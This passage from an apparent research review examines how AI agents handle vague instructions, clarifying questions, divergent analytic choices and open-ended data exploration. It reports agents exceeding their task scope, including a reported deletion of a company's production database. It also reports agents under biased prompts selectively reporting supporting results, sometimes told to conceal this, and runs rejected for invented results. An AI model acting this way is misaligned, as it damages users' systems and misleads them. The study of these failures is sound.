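Unclear targets did the most harm. Among runs where agents acted, the share that did the right thing and nothing more fell from 67.9 per cent with the clearest targets to 8.6 per cent with the vaguest. Making the intended action vaguer reduced that share only from 50.9 to 29.4 per cent. If an instruction names one expired test file, an agent can often work out from the file and its surroundings what the user wants done. But if four files fit the description, the surroundings may not show which one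 the user meant, and agents tended to pick a plausible one. Acting on the vaguest targets went wrong about nine times in ten, so almost any clarifying question would have been worth asking. Yet agents still acted in 59.5 per cent of those runs, compared with 70.9 per cent of runs with the clearest targets.

Warnings of wide damage had almost no effect on whether agents acted. They acted in 65.5 per cent of runs when the damage would stay contained and 64.0 per cent when it could spread through a shared or production system. Ji and colleagues explain that when the target is unclear, the agent can list the candidates and ask which one the user meant, but a warning signals danger without pointing to any missing fact. The same explanation fits the results when the intended action became vaguer. Claude Haiku 4.5, running in Claude Code, asked more often at first, in up to 63.1 per cent of runs,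 and then less often at the vaguest level, where it had nothing specific to ask about.

Under the decision rule, the higher the stakes, the less doubt an agent should need before it asks. These agents seem to have responded to the doubt but not the stakes. The evidence is imperfect because the averages include runs with a clear target. An operator who names one production server and asks for a restart probably wants the restart, so a warning alone is no reason to stop. A better test would include only dangerous tasks with unclear targets.

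How often agents exceeded the task's scope also depended on the type of system. They did so in 14 to 38 per cent of runs on systems where the job was to change a single object, such as a file or a branch. The rate was 60 per cent for deployment and traffic control and 77 per cent for infrastructure and monitoring, where one setting can affect everything that depends on it. An agent at PocketOS also went beyond its task when it reportedly deleted the company's production database while working on a test environment.

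The harness influenced whether an agent that stopped also asked a question. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8 per cent of runs in OpenAI's Codex harness but only 10.5 per cent in OpenCode, where it more often ended with a plan or a dry run. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex gives the model an explicit tool for asking the user, which encourages it to ask, but they didn't test this by adding or removing such a tool. The model made a bigger difference than the harness. Within OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38.3 per cent of runs and DeepSeek-V4 in 1.7 per cent.

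Asking more questions didn't make Codex-5.1-mini safer when it did act. It crossed a boundary in 67.8 per cent of the runs where it acted in Codex, the worst of the five results, and in about 56 per cent in OpenCode. So a tool for asking questions may help an agent that already has doubts, but it doesn't stop one that is confident and wrong. These figures don't predict how often accidents happen in practice, because two of the three models were small and the test left out the approval steps that real companies have.

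### What makes a question good

An agent can also ask questions and learn little from them. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) evaluated agents' questions using 750 short programming problems. Each problem had three versions: one without its goal, one without some technical requirements (which the paper calls premises), and one with a vague word in place of a precise term. Agents then questioned a simulated user who followed a script.

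Their first measure, key question coverage, is the share of the user's main intentions that the agent's questions address. Missing premises recall is the share of the missing requirements that the agent has recovered by the end of the conversation. Average turns to clarify is how many turns it took, on average, to recover each one. That average leaves out requirements the agent never recovered, so an agent that gives up early can look efficient. To correct for this, Li and colleagues combine recall and speed in a fourth measure, efficiency-adjusted recall:

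EAR = (1/|*P*|) Σ 1/log₂(turn(*p*) + 1).

*P* is the set of missing requirements, and the sum covers each requirement *p* that the agent recovered. A requirement counts as 1 if the agent recovers it in the first turn, 0.63 in the second and 0.5 in the third. Suppose a request to sort a list leaves out the order and the data type. An agent that asks about both in the first turn scores 1, while one that asks about the order in the first turn and the data type in the third scores 0.75.

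| Agent | Missing requirements recovered | Average turns | EAR (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT5-Coder | 95% | 1.5 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 93% | 1.9 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5 in Codex | 75% | 1.7 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 64% | 2.4 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5 in Aider | 40% | 1.6 | 0.29 |

GPT5-Coder tended to group its questions into one turn, while Qwen2.5-Coder often asked one question, waited for the answer, and only then found that it needed something else. Agents that asked good opening questions did not always do as well over a full conversation. GPT-5's opening questions in Aider, another coding harness, covered 83 per cent of the key intentions in a single-reply test, but its questions over a full conversation covered only 38 per cent.

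Agents had the most trouble with vague terms such as "clean up". They can mistake "clean up the list" for a complete instruction, while a missing requirement is easier to notice. When GPT-4o wrote code without asking anything, it passed the tests on 6.7 per cent of problems with a vague term and about 10 per cent of those that were incomplete in other ways, compared with 89 per cent once the details were clear. But each problem's tests accept only one behaviour, and the incomplete wording often doesn't determine which, so even an excellent programmer would fail many of them by guessing. Every agent also had instructions to seek clarification, so ClarEval measures how well agents ask when told to, not whether they would ask unprompted.

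Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that asking more questions didn't necessarily produce more information. Qwen 3 Coder averaged six questions per issue and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged four, yet the answers added about the same amount of new information. Claude Sonnet 4 read the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there. Qwen 3 Coder often searched the code for the files it needed to change even after the user had told it which ones they were.

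### Training a model to ask

*Asking What Matters* describes an attempt to train a small model, CLARITI, to write better questions for a separate coding agent. The researchers first removed different kinds of information from software issues to see which omissions were associated with the most failures. Missing error messages appeared to matter most, although the estimates were too uncertain to rank the categories firmly. They then trained the model by rewarding questions that were specific, answerable by the user, not already answered in the issue, and aimed at the most useful kinds of information.

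On 250 incomplete issues, the coding agent solved 22.4 per cent without any questions and 41.6 per cent when it had the full issue. It solved 36.8 per cent with CLARITI's questions and 35.6 per cent with GPT-5's, a difference of only three issues, but CLARITI asked 3.0 questions per issue and GPT-5 asked 5.1. Training CLARITI without the reward for answerable questions lowered the rate to 24.4 per cent, barely better than not asking. The researchers believe that useless exchanges clutter the information the coding agent works from.

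Even after training, only about 37 per cent of CLARITI's questions were about something missing from the short issue but present in the full one. The full issue is a rough stand-in for what a real user would know, since people may know more than they wrote down, or have forgotten some of it. The training dealt mainly with what to ask. Every issue in the final test was incomplete, so the results can't show whether CLARITI would ask no questions when nothing was missing. It asked no questions about one issue for which GPT-5 produced only unanswerable ones, but the researchers think this was a by-product of penalising bad questions.

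### When to ask during a long task

CLARITI asked all its questions before the coding agent started work. In a longer task, an agent may find out what it needs to know only after looking around, but by then it may have built on a wrong assumption. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express the trade-off as

VOI(*t*) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − *C*(*t*)),

where *C*(*t*) is the share of the work done by time *t* that depends on the missing detail. If three quarters of the work depends on it, the answer can keep at most a quarter of its original value. The formula assumes that the agent can't undo that work.

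To measure the effect, they took 84 incomplete tasks, prevented the agents from asking questions, and supplied the missing detail after a set percentage of the steps an agent usually needed with full instructions. The table shows the share of tasks that an agent completed in at least one of three attempts. The first pair of columns covers tasks with a missing goal, and the second covers tasks with a missing input, such as which data source to use.

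| When the detail arrived | Goal, tool-use tasks | Goal, code repair | Input, tool-use tasks | Input, code repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| 10% | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.79 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.79 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.63 |

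In the tool-use tasks, learning the goal helped the agent greatly 10 per cent of the way through and not at all by 70 per cent. These tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so 10 per cent means the first or second action. Gulati and colleagues conclude that an answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer. Their code-repair results contradict this, because even an answer at 90 per cent was better than none. Perhaps an agent can rewrite code more easily than it can reverse a series of tool calls. But the code-repair figures come from only 18 tasks, and some are higher than the score agents got with full instructions, so the small differences between them mean little. A third set of tasks, simulated office work, was so hard that timing made no clear difference.

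Agents that were free to ask questions during the office tasks tended to ask late or not at all. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of sessions, on average 43 per cent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 per cent, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. If goals matter as early in other work as they did in the tool-use tasks, most of these questions would have come too late to settle what the goal was.

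This is compatible with Claude Sonnet 4's habit of reading the code first. Reading a file doesn't commit the agent to anything, so *C*(*t*) stays near zero until the agent starts building. The retailer's agent could look through the tables before asking what "repeat" means, as long as it asks before fitting a model.

### The case against asking more

A question can disrupt a user's work for longer than it takes to answer. Gulati and colleagues cite older research on people at work, which found that the harm from an interruption depends on its timing and that people need time to recover from a badly timed one. Users may also take less notice of requests that come often. Ji and colleagues quote Anthropic figures showing that Claude Code users approve 93 per cent of permission prompts. Most of those requests could simply be harmless, but users who approve nearly all of them have little reason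 to read each one closely.

Extra questions may not improve the work. In *Asking What Matters*, success levelled off as the number of questions rose, and users could answer a smaller share of them. The decision rule depends on the chance of a useful answer, so the smaller share weakens the case for asking. In the retailer's example, the right answer would save 3 hours and asking would take half an hour, so asking is worthwhile only if that chance is better than one in six.

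Sometimes the user doesn't know that a requirement exists. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, examined 100 real sessions with coding agents and found that 56 per cent of first instructions left out requirements that later proved necessary. They judged that the project itself contained enough information for an agent to infer 52 per cent of the useful requirements that users added later. In their main example, a shop's checkout keeps timing out and the owner asks for a feature that retries the payment. The logs show that the first payment usually went through and only the confirmation got lost, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. The owner hasn't noticed this, so the agent has to find it by reading the logs rather than by asking.

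Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks of this kind, each with five requirements that an agent could discover from the project. The first instruction covered at most two. When the instruction spelled out all five, eight strong models met them all on 61 to 83 per cent of tasks. When it didn't, their success rates fell by 53 to 67 percentage points, with GPT-5.6-Sol dropping from 64.1 to 10.9 per cent. Everyday losses are probably smaller, because the researchers designed the gaps to be large and this measure gave no credit for meeting four requirements out of five.

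Feedback helped, but it came only after the agent had delivered faulty work. Kimi-K3's success rate rose from 21.9 per cent on its first attempt to 59.4 per cent after up to four. Between attempts, a simulated user reported problems such as a double charge. Planning before acting didn't raise the success rate of any of the three models tested this way, partly because they often stopped exploring too soon and then carried out an incomplete plan. In 21 of 100 failed runs the researchers examined, the agent's own test had printed evidence of the problem, but the agent never fixed it.

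The models did worst on research tasks, which included machine-learning experiments and measurements of devices. On their first attempt, counting partial credit, the eight models earned 56 to 81 per cent of the score they got with complete instructions on software tasks, and 30 to 66 per cent on research tasks. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to mistakes being harder to notice in research. Software that breaks an unstated requirement often fails when the agent runs it, but an analysis with the wrong controls or the wrong range of data can run without an error.

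## How agents choose among defensible methods

Two sound analyses of the same data can reach different answers. Users can prevent some of this disagreement by naming the target and the measure of success, the two details that Ambig-DS removed. But the agent still has to make analytic choices, such as which records to leave out and which statistical model to fit.

### Why one question has many valid analyses

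Human analysts disagree in the same way. In 2018, Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 research teams the same football data and asked whether referees were more likely to show red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. Twenty teams found statistically significant evidence that they were, and nine did not (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026, *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*). The teams' estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players to nearly three times the odds for light-skinned players (odds ratios of 0.89 to 2.93; Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026, *ForkSCOPE*).

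Balaji and colleagues compared code from 19 of these teams with 204 analyses of the same data by AI agents. They found 17 decisions that many analysts faced and disagreed on, such as how to handle players with no skin-tone rating, and whether to count players in the middle of the skin-tone scale as dark, light or neither.

The number of possible analyses grows quickly because choices multiply. The retailer's agent already had three two-way choices, over guest checkouts, the comparison period and the statistical method, which make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 analyses. If it must also decide whether to count cancelled orders, whether to leave out trade buyers, and whether to measure delay by the average delivery time or by the share of late parcels, the six choices make 2⁶ = 64 analyses. Ten two-way choices make 1,024, though some combinations won't make sense. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao,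 2026), an agent listed the decisions behind ten published papers and found between 10 and 28 in each.

### Many agents, one dataset

Bertran and colleagues repeated the football experiment with agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen3 models. They added two other datasets and told every agent exactly which quantity to estimate. A separate AI auditor rejected a third of the 4,946 runs for faults such as invented results or estimating the wrong quantity. The other 3,303 still gave different results, which an unclear target can't explain because all the agents had the same one. On a question about television news and political views, the estimated relationship was positive in some accepted analyses and negative in others.

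Gao and Xiao gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of trading records for one American investment fund and asked how six features of the market had changed. The agents disagreed most about trading volume. Those that measured it in dollars found a typical rise of 6.1 per cent a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6 per cent. This choice accounted for 95 per cent of the variation between agents. Both answers can be right, because when the share price rises, people can spend more money while trading fewer shares. A clarifying question would have settled most of the disagreement, since the person who asked could say which kind of volume mattered.

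Asking the user would have helped less with market efficiency. Many agents measured it by autocorrelation, which shows how well one price movement predicts the next. Some kept the autocorrelation's sign and others used only its size. The first group found a typical change of −0.6 per cent a year and the second +1.6 per cent. Few users would know about the choice between these measures or have a view on it.

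Agents' estimates can vary more than their conclusions. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked agents whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already studied with the same survey data. They ran Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, 20 times each. The agents fitted hundreds of models and got some significant results in each direction, but they concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in only 2 of the 20 Claude Code runs and 3 of the 20 Codex runs. Among the human teams, 8 of 72 had reached that conclusion.

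### How the prompt can change the conclusion

Bertran and colleagues also varied the agent's persona, the part of the prompt that describes its attitude to the task. One persona doubted the hypothesis, one believed it, and two were told to search for analyses that supported it. The most extreme prompt told the agent to maximise the supporting evidence and not to mention this in its report. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher under this prompt than under the doubting persona, by 34 percentage points on the television question and by 66 on a question about AI coding tools. Belief or doubt alone made only a modest difference. The auditor rejected 57 per cent of runs under the most extreme prompt and 23 per cent under a neutral one. These rejections reduced the persona's effect but didn't remove it.

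In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) found that a stated belief could change the results AI agents reported. They gave Claude Code agents a short paragraph of pro- or anti-immigration views, then set them all the same question about immigration and welfare and told them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 models over ten rounds and chose one to report. The two groups' reported effects differed by 0.020 on average, or 72 per cent of the gap between human researchers with opposing views. The groups' results were nearly identical at first, but diverged as the agents decided what to try next, and diverged further when they chose which result to report. A smaller gap of 0.008 remained even after Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to break any link between immigration and attitudes.

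Most of these reports passed review. Across four research questions, an AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of 160 reports, and at least two of three human reviewers passed 31 of the 40 they checked. But the reviewers worked from summaries of the methods, and the humans agreed with one another only weakly, so passing doesn't establish that an analysis was correct.

Alizadeh and colleagues got a different result on the same question. When they told agents to believe that immigration strongly reduces support for social policy, the average estimate hardly moved, from −0.008 to −0.007 for both Claude Code and Codex. Part of the difference may come from what the two studies measured. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged the estimates from all the statistical models in each run and compared one belief with none, while Miao and colleagues compared the single results that agents with opposite beliefs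 chose to report. This can't fully explain the difference, because Miao and colleagues' agents also differed in the statistical models they tried. The studies also used different Claude models, and neither study shows which difference mattered.

Telling agents to find support for the hypothesis had a much larger effect. Alizadeh and colleagues instructed them to try defensible alternatives and select the results closest to the hypothesis. Claude Code then declared support in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2 under the neutral prompt, although its estimates had changed little. Codex went from 3 to 5. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's change mainly to plans that omitted a rule for what would count as support. But the number of such plans rose only from 9 to 12 of 20, and writing a rule in advance gave little protection, since at least six of the eight runs that had one also declared support.

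This is a reason for the retailer to ask the agent why repeat purchases fell, rather than ask it to show that slow delivery was to blame.

### Variation between runs and shared leanings

Agents can produce different results even with the same prompt and model. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) had six models write code to analyse public appointments in a Canadian province, with ten attempts at each combination of settings. Estimates varied between attempts with identical settings, even when the models' randomness setting was zero. The estimates fell into clusters, largely because the models prepared the data differently, such as in how they sorted records or treated missing names. Most attempts found no significant relationship, but a few could have led to the opposite conclusion. The models wrote their code without seeing any results, so an agent that inspects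 its output might behave differently.

Repeated runs expose this kind of variation, but they can't expose a preference that all the runs share. The difference is clearer if a run's estimate is written as

estimate = *μ* + *a* + *b* + *e*.

*μ* is the average result across all sound analyses, *a* is a leaning all models share, *b* is one model's own leaning, and *e* is the variation from run to run. Averaging many runs of one model shrinks *e* towards zero but leaves *a* and *b* unchanged. Adding models from other companies can reduce *b* but not *a*.

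Gao and Xiao's agents show how strong *b* can be. To measure market efficiency, 87 per cent of the agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose autocorrelation, while every agent running Claude Opus 4.6 chose a different measure, the variance ratio. Someone who ran only Opus would not have learned that the choice of measure mattered. In a further test, 34 of 35 Codex agents counted volume in shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. The middle half of the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points for Claude and 1.7 for Codex. Codex's estimates looked more certain because nearly all its agents had made the same choice.

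There is also some evidence that models from different companies favor similar methods. Alizadeh and colleagues compared the choices behind each statistical model and found that Claude Code and Codex resembled each other more than either resembled the human teams. For instance, both rarely included Eastern European countries. These choices didn't always affect the answer, and the agents' estimates were close to the human teams' estimates for most of the outcomes studied.

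*The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) reports that 74 per cent of AI-generated economics papers used difference-in-differences, compared with 24 per cent of human ones. This method estimates an event's effect by taking the change in a group the event affected and subtracting the change in a group it didn't. The figures probably overstate the AI systems' preference for the method itself, since the systems also came up with the research ideas and may have favoured questions that suit it.

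### A mistake that every run made

Agreement between runs can also hide an error. *Three tips we learnt from benchmarking Claude as a quant analyst* describes how Nesta, a British research foundation, tested which analytical jobs it could hand to an agent. In one test, Claude had to combine messy administrative spreadsheets into a single dataset. Every run succeeded when the records were consistent. In a harder version, the reporting method changed partway through the series, so the earlier and later figures weren't comparable without an adjustment.

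The first prompt told Claude to deal with changes in reporting and methodology as appropriate. Every run returned a clean dataset that looked finished, but none produced a comparable series. When the prompt said that a change had happened in a particular year, about 20 per cent of runs succeeded. Every run succeeded once the prompt explained exactly how the definition had changed. Claude could evidently make the adjustment, but it couldn't reliably work out which one was needed. Running the first prompt another hundred times might well have produced another hundred wrong datasets, with no sign of the error in the spread of results.

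Nesta found that the programming language, an otherwise irrelevant detail, could also determine the method. When Nesta asked for the effects of several features on survey answers, Claude reported effects for individuals in every run that used R, and average effects for the population in runs that used Python. Both are legitimate answers to slightly different questions. Nesta attributes the difference to the most popular software libraries in each language. An analyst who preferred Python would have had no reason to suspect that the language had affected the result.

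In a difference-in-differences study, the agent's modelling choices changed the main estimate by up to 100 per cent. Nesta's analysts had concluded that the data violated the method's core assumptions. The agent did not reach that conclusion in any run, although it raised concerns in some and described the evidence as reassuring or inconclusive in most. A reader could have seen from the spread of estimates that the result was fragile, but not that the method was unsuitable.

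Nesta first ran these tests on Claude Opus 4.6 and saw no change when it repeated them on Claude Fable 5. Nesta doesn't say how many runs it made, so the 20 per cent figure is only approximate. The agent did much better at building a model to sort records into categories, a task with a clear score, and beat Nesta's human benchmark in every run.

### Showing users the options an agent passed over

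An analysis may involve dozens of choices, too many for an agent to ask the user about each one. Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Path Maps*, propose displaying the alternatives after the agent has finished. The version they tested is a grid. Each column is a complete analysis, ordered from the lowest result to the highest, and each row is an option, such as adjusting for gender. Marked boxes show which analyses used each option. The user can click on an analysis or an option to read the reasons for it, and can see the code behind each analysis.

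They tested this with 48 people who knew some statistics but weren't experts. Each person considered two questions, one about whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs and one about what helps groups of capuchin monkeys win fights. For one question, they saw a single analysis with the lowest or highest result available. For the other, they saw three or nine analyses. They gave their best estimate before and after, and the researchers calculated how far the result had pulled them:

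weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (displayed result − first estimate).

Someone whose estimate moves from 0 to 4 after seeing a result of 10 has given that result a weight of 0.4. Seeing several analyses lowered the weight people gave to extreme results by about 0.28, and their final estimates ended closer to the middle of the range. They also spent over two minutes longer on the task and found it more mentally demanding. Their stated uncertainty hardly widened, though, so many seem to have changed their estimates without becoming much less sure of them. Showing people nine analyses had no clear advantage over showing them three.

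Participants rarely thought of alternatives themselves. When asked what they would try next, only six named a specific variable or model. Users who can't think of another method have little basis for rejecting the agent's, which may help explain why analysts in a randomized trial followed the agent's preferences.

The design probably exaggerates the benefit, because the comparison was always with the most extreme result. A single analysis from the middle of the range would have misled people less. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also took their alternatives from a set that human experts had already judged defensible. In a working version, the agent would have to come up with the alternatives and discard the bad ones itself.

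### Running many analyses and reporting the spread

In a multiverse analysis, researchers run every defensible combination of choices and report all the results. This used to take too much labour for most researchers. The human study that Gao and Xiao copied for their trading experiment took the equivalent of 27 years of work, while their agents took about 25 hours and cost $1,558.

Gao and Xiao then built a system that applies the idea to published papers. One agent lists the possible choices, a second rates each option before anyone has seen the results, a third runs the combinations, and a fourth checks the code. They tried it on ten papers from a management journal, at a median cost of $56 each. In one paper, 95 per cent of the analyses agreed with the published direction of the effect, but only 3 per cent were also statistically significant. In another, the conclusion depended heavily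 on how the outcome was defined. It held in 58 per cent of analyses that used the published definition and in 2 per cent of those that used an alternative.

These percentages depend on which analyses are in the set and how finely they are divided, so they are not the probability that a conclusion is true. If two of four analyses support a claim, support is 50 per cent. If five near-copies then replace one of the supporting analyses, support rises to six out of eight, or 75 per cent, although nobody has learned anything new.

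They also depend on who decides what is defensible. In Gao and Xiao's study, the rating agent called 952 options valid, 281 invalid and 624, about a third, questionable. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) acknowledges a related weakness in its method. A single AI auditor rated the options for each paper, and the researchers don't know how much the ratings would change if another agent repeated the work.

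Judging whether an option is valid requires an argument about the method, not a count of results. In one of the ten papers, the rating agent rejected the paper's own sample because it was selected using something that happened after the treatment. That objection would hold even if every other analyst had used the same sample. The retailer would make the same mistake if it studied the effect of slow delivery only among customers who later ordered again, since that leaves out the customers whom slow delivery drove away.

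Miao and colleagues propose a measure of how unusual a reported result is among the alternatives, which they call the m-value. If *T* is the result of an analysis drawn from the set and *t* is the reported result, then

*m* = 2 × min{P(*T* ≤ *t*), P(*T* ≥ *t*)}.

If 60 of 4,000 analyses give a result at least as high as the reported one, *m* is 2 × 60/4,000 = 0.03. When they calculated *m* for human analyses of immigration and welfare, 13.5 per cent of the results had a value below 0.05, compared with the 5 per cent expected from typical draws from the agents' analyses. They consider this consistent with selective reporting. But about a fifth of the human analyses used methods that the agents hadn't tried, so some may look extreme only because agents and people prefer different methods. Even the only correct analysis can have a low m-value. In Nesta's test, a result with the right adjustment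 could have looked like an outlier beside the runs that missed it.

Letting agents discuss their methods doesn't reliably bring their estimates closer together. In Gao and Xiao's trading experiment, agents received written reviews from other agents and 42 per cent changed their measure, but the spread of estimates stayed almost the same. Gao and Xiao then showed them the five top-rated reports. This sharply narrowed the spread among agents using some measures, but apparently because the agents imitated the reports. When measuring trading volume, 87 per cent of the agents that had counted dollars switched to shares, and 68 per cent of those that had counted shares switched to dollars.

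## Finding questions in data when none is given

In the experiments so far, someone gave the agent a question, however vague. In open-ended exploration, the agent starts with only the data. If the retailer handed over its database and asked only for something worth knowing, the agent would have to choose which tables to open, which patterns to follow up and when to stop. *Hunt Instead of Wait*, the paper that distinguishes "investigatory" from "executional" intelligence, tests this ability with DDR-Bench, a benchmark from February 2026.

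### A database and a name

For each task, the agent gets a database, tools for running SQL queries and Python code, and the name or number of one patient, person or company. Of the 291 patients, people and companies, 100 are patients in MIMIC-IV, a set of records from a Boston hospital, and 91 are people in GLOBEM, a study that tracked sleep, movement and phone use. The other 100 are American companies whose financial figures come from their annual reports (10-Ks).

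In one run of about 60 steps, Claude 4.5 Sonnet listed the hospital's tables and looked up a patient's age, sex and date of death. Dozens of queries later, it was checking which risk factors for stroke the patient had because it had found a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, though nobody had asked about strokes.

The agent isn't completely free, because its instructions require it to keep exploring until it is certain that it can learn nothing more. A human analyst would also have to judge whether more exploration was worth the time.

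### Scoring a report that answers no question

The researchers withheld the same patients' clinical notes and the written sections of the same companies' annual reports. GPT-5 mini turned this text into 1,623 short facts, and more than fifty domain experts checked that an analyst could reasonably infer each one from the tables. GLOBEM has no such text, so the remaining 435 of the 2,058 items come from questionnaires that its participants answered before and after the study. One such item is whether a person's anxiety improved, worsened or stayed about the same.

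GPT-5 mini also scores the agent's findings by checking whether they support each fact. For GLOBEM, it answers the multiple-choice question from the findings alone, and the benchmark compares its answer with the questionnaire. Accuracy is the share of items scored as correct. On the hospital and company items, the model's decisions matched human labels with F1 scores (a measure of agreement) of about 90 per cent.

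A judge can check an insight against a fact much more easily than it can rate one on a scale. *DataSTORM* (2026) reports that the original judge for InsightBench, another exploration benchmark, nearly always gave 7 out of 10, even when the insights clearly didn't match. The judge, Llama 3, had copied that number from its instructions.

DDR-Bench scores both the notes made during an investigation and the report the agent wrote at the end. The researchers asked the same model for a short note after every step on what that step had shown. Each cell below gives the percentage of facts the notes supported, then the percentage the final report supported. The overall figure also averages in a second way of weighting the items.

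| Model | Hospital | Wearables | Companies | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 34 / 33 | 40 / 39 | 77 / 61 | 47.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 27 / 28 | 38 / 39 | 61 / 38 | 38.8 |
| GLM-4.6 | 23 / 24 | 42 / 38 | 60 / 36 | 37.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27 / 30 | 38 / 38 | 45 / 41 | 37.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 32 / 29 | 37 / 37 | 51 / 31 | 36.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25 / 20 | 35 / 37 | 44 / 21 | 30.7 |

Claude's lead comes almost entirely from the company data. On the wearables items, random guessing among three options would score about 33 per cent, so no model learned much about people's moods from their phones. The company column also shows that most of these agents noted many more facts while working than they put in the report, and Gemini 3 Flash left out more than half of its facts.

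Low scores could mean that agents investigate badly or that the facts are hard to extract even for an agent that knows what to look for. To separate the two, the researchers turned each checklist item into an explicit question and gave the questions to one mid-sized model, Qwen3-Next-80B. On company data, its accuracy was 71 per cent with the questions, compared with 46 for its notes and 31 for its report, so much of the difficulty on those tasks was knowing what to ask. On hospital data, accuracy was only 27 per cent with the questions, compared with 17 for its notes and 21 for its report, so the model usually failed even when told what to look for. On wearables data, the questions didn't help at all. Stronger models might show a different pattern.

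### How long agents explored and when they stopped

Accuracy on the notes rose slowly, then quickly, then levelled off. The models that finished highest, including Claude, tended to begin their rapid improvement later, after exploring for longer. Most of the gain per token came near the end, from a few narrow queries that tested a specific idea. The researchers interpret this as implicit planning, since the agents followed a coherent course without writing out a plan.

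They also measured how evenly an agent spread its attention across the data. If the agent reads *n* different fields, and *p_i* is the share of all its reads that go to field *i*, then

*H* = −Σ *p_i* log₂ *p_i* / log₂ *n*.

An agent that reads four fields ten times each scores 1 for evenness, while one that reads one field 37 times and the other three once each scores about 0.25. The most accurate runs were usually in the middle on both evenness and the share of the database they covered. Weaker models often opened few fields and spread their reads evenly among them, so they lacked both breadth and focus.

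The researchers examined 206 missed facts by hand and attributed 58 per cent of them to too little exploration. Some agents never opened the relevant tables, mainly because they stopped early. Others found the right data but didn't look into it further.

Making an agent continue would not necessarily fix this. A longer run produces more notes, so it has more chances to match a fact even if the agent chooses its queries badly. The final reports can also improve with less exploration. When the researchers had Qwen3-Next reason at greater length before each step, it took 12 steps on company data instead of 28. The accuracy of its notes fell from 46 to 36 per cent, but the accuracy of its reports rose from 31 to 37 per cent. Adding a memory or splitting the work between several agents mostly lowered scores.

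### Scores from later systems

Few scores have been published for newer models. *Structured Composition of Verifiable Atomic Insights for Table-to-Report Generation* (Lin, Liu and Tang, 2026) reports that a system using GPT-5.5 scored 41 per cent on the hospital data, 43 on wearables and 79 on companies. That is only a little better than Claude 4.5 Sonnet a year earlier. The comparison is loose, because the researchers used 100 of the 291 tasks for training and tested on the rest. The system also leaves little of the exploring to the model. It runs all the queries that fit a fixed set of patterns, discards about 85 per cent of the results as uninteresting, and has GPT-5.5 combine what remains. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well GPT-5.5 would explore by itself.

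In *Charts as Epistemic Actions for Experience-Driven Agentic Data Analysis*, Wang, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5, two versions of GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the company part of DDR-Bench. They report that the agents were more accurate when given written lessons from earlier analyses, including when to draw a chart. In a separate test with supplied questions, agents that could see only charts were better at spotting trends and anomalies than agents that could see only text. Yet when they could choose, both versions of GPT-5.6 drew charts in only 2 of 200 tasks. An agent without a question depends on noticing the unexpected, so drawing so few charts could cause it to miss trends and anomalies.

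### What a checklist of known facts leaves out

Doctors, companies or study participants had already recorded every fact on the DDR-Bench checklist. Recovering these facts shows that an agent can navigate a database, but an important finding may be one that nobody has written down. If the retailer's annual report attributed the fall in repeat purchases to slow deliveries, an agent scored on a checklist based on that report would get credit for giving the same explanation, but not for discovering that the checkout page had stopped linking orders to accounts.

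The checklist items also count equally, so for one patient, "female" counts as much as a diagnosis of metastatic stomach cancer. The experts screened every item, but some look hard to infer from tables. One attributes an electricity company's higher earnings in 2024 mainly to favourable tax rulings, which might not be clear from its financial figures. An agent also loses no marks for false or trivial claims about anything outside the checklist.

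The researchers tried to address the first problem by studying the notes that hadn't helped with any checklist item. GPT-5 mini compared two models' leftover notes on the same patient, person or company and chose the more useful set. The resulting ranking was close to the ranking by accuracy, so the checklist probably doesn't penalise models for exploring elsewhere. But GPT-5 mini didn't see the data, so it could have chosen notes because of a striking false claim. The ranking also doesn't show whether even the best model's leftover notes were worth reading.

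### Searching for surprise

AutoDiscovery, a system from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, uses surprise to decide what to investigate. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) argue in *AutoDiscovery* that "interesting" is too vague to guide a search because even scientists disagree about what is interesting. Surprise is easier to define, as a change in belief after seeing evidence.

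The system starts with a dataset, a description of it and a budget of 500 hypotheses. A language model proposes an experiment and a hypothesis that predicts the result. Other copies of the model write the code, run it, interpret the output and check that the code carried out the planned experiment. The system then prompts the model many times to judge whether the hypothesis is true, first without the results and then with them.

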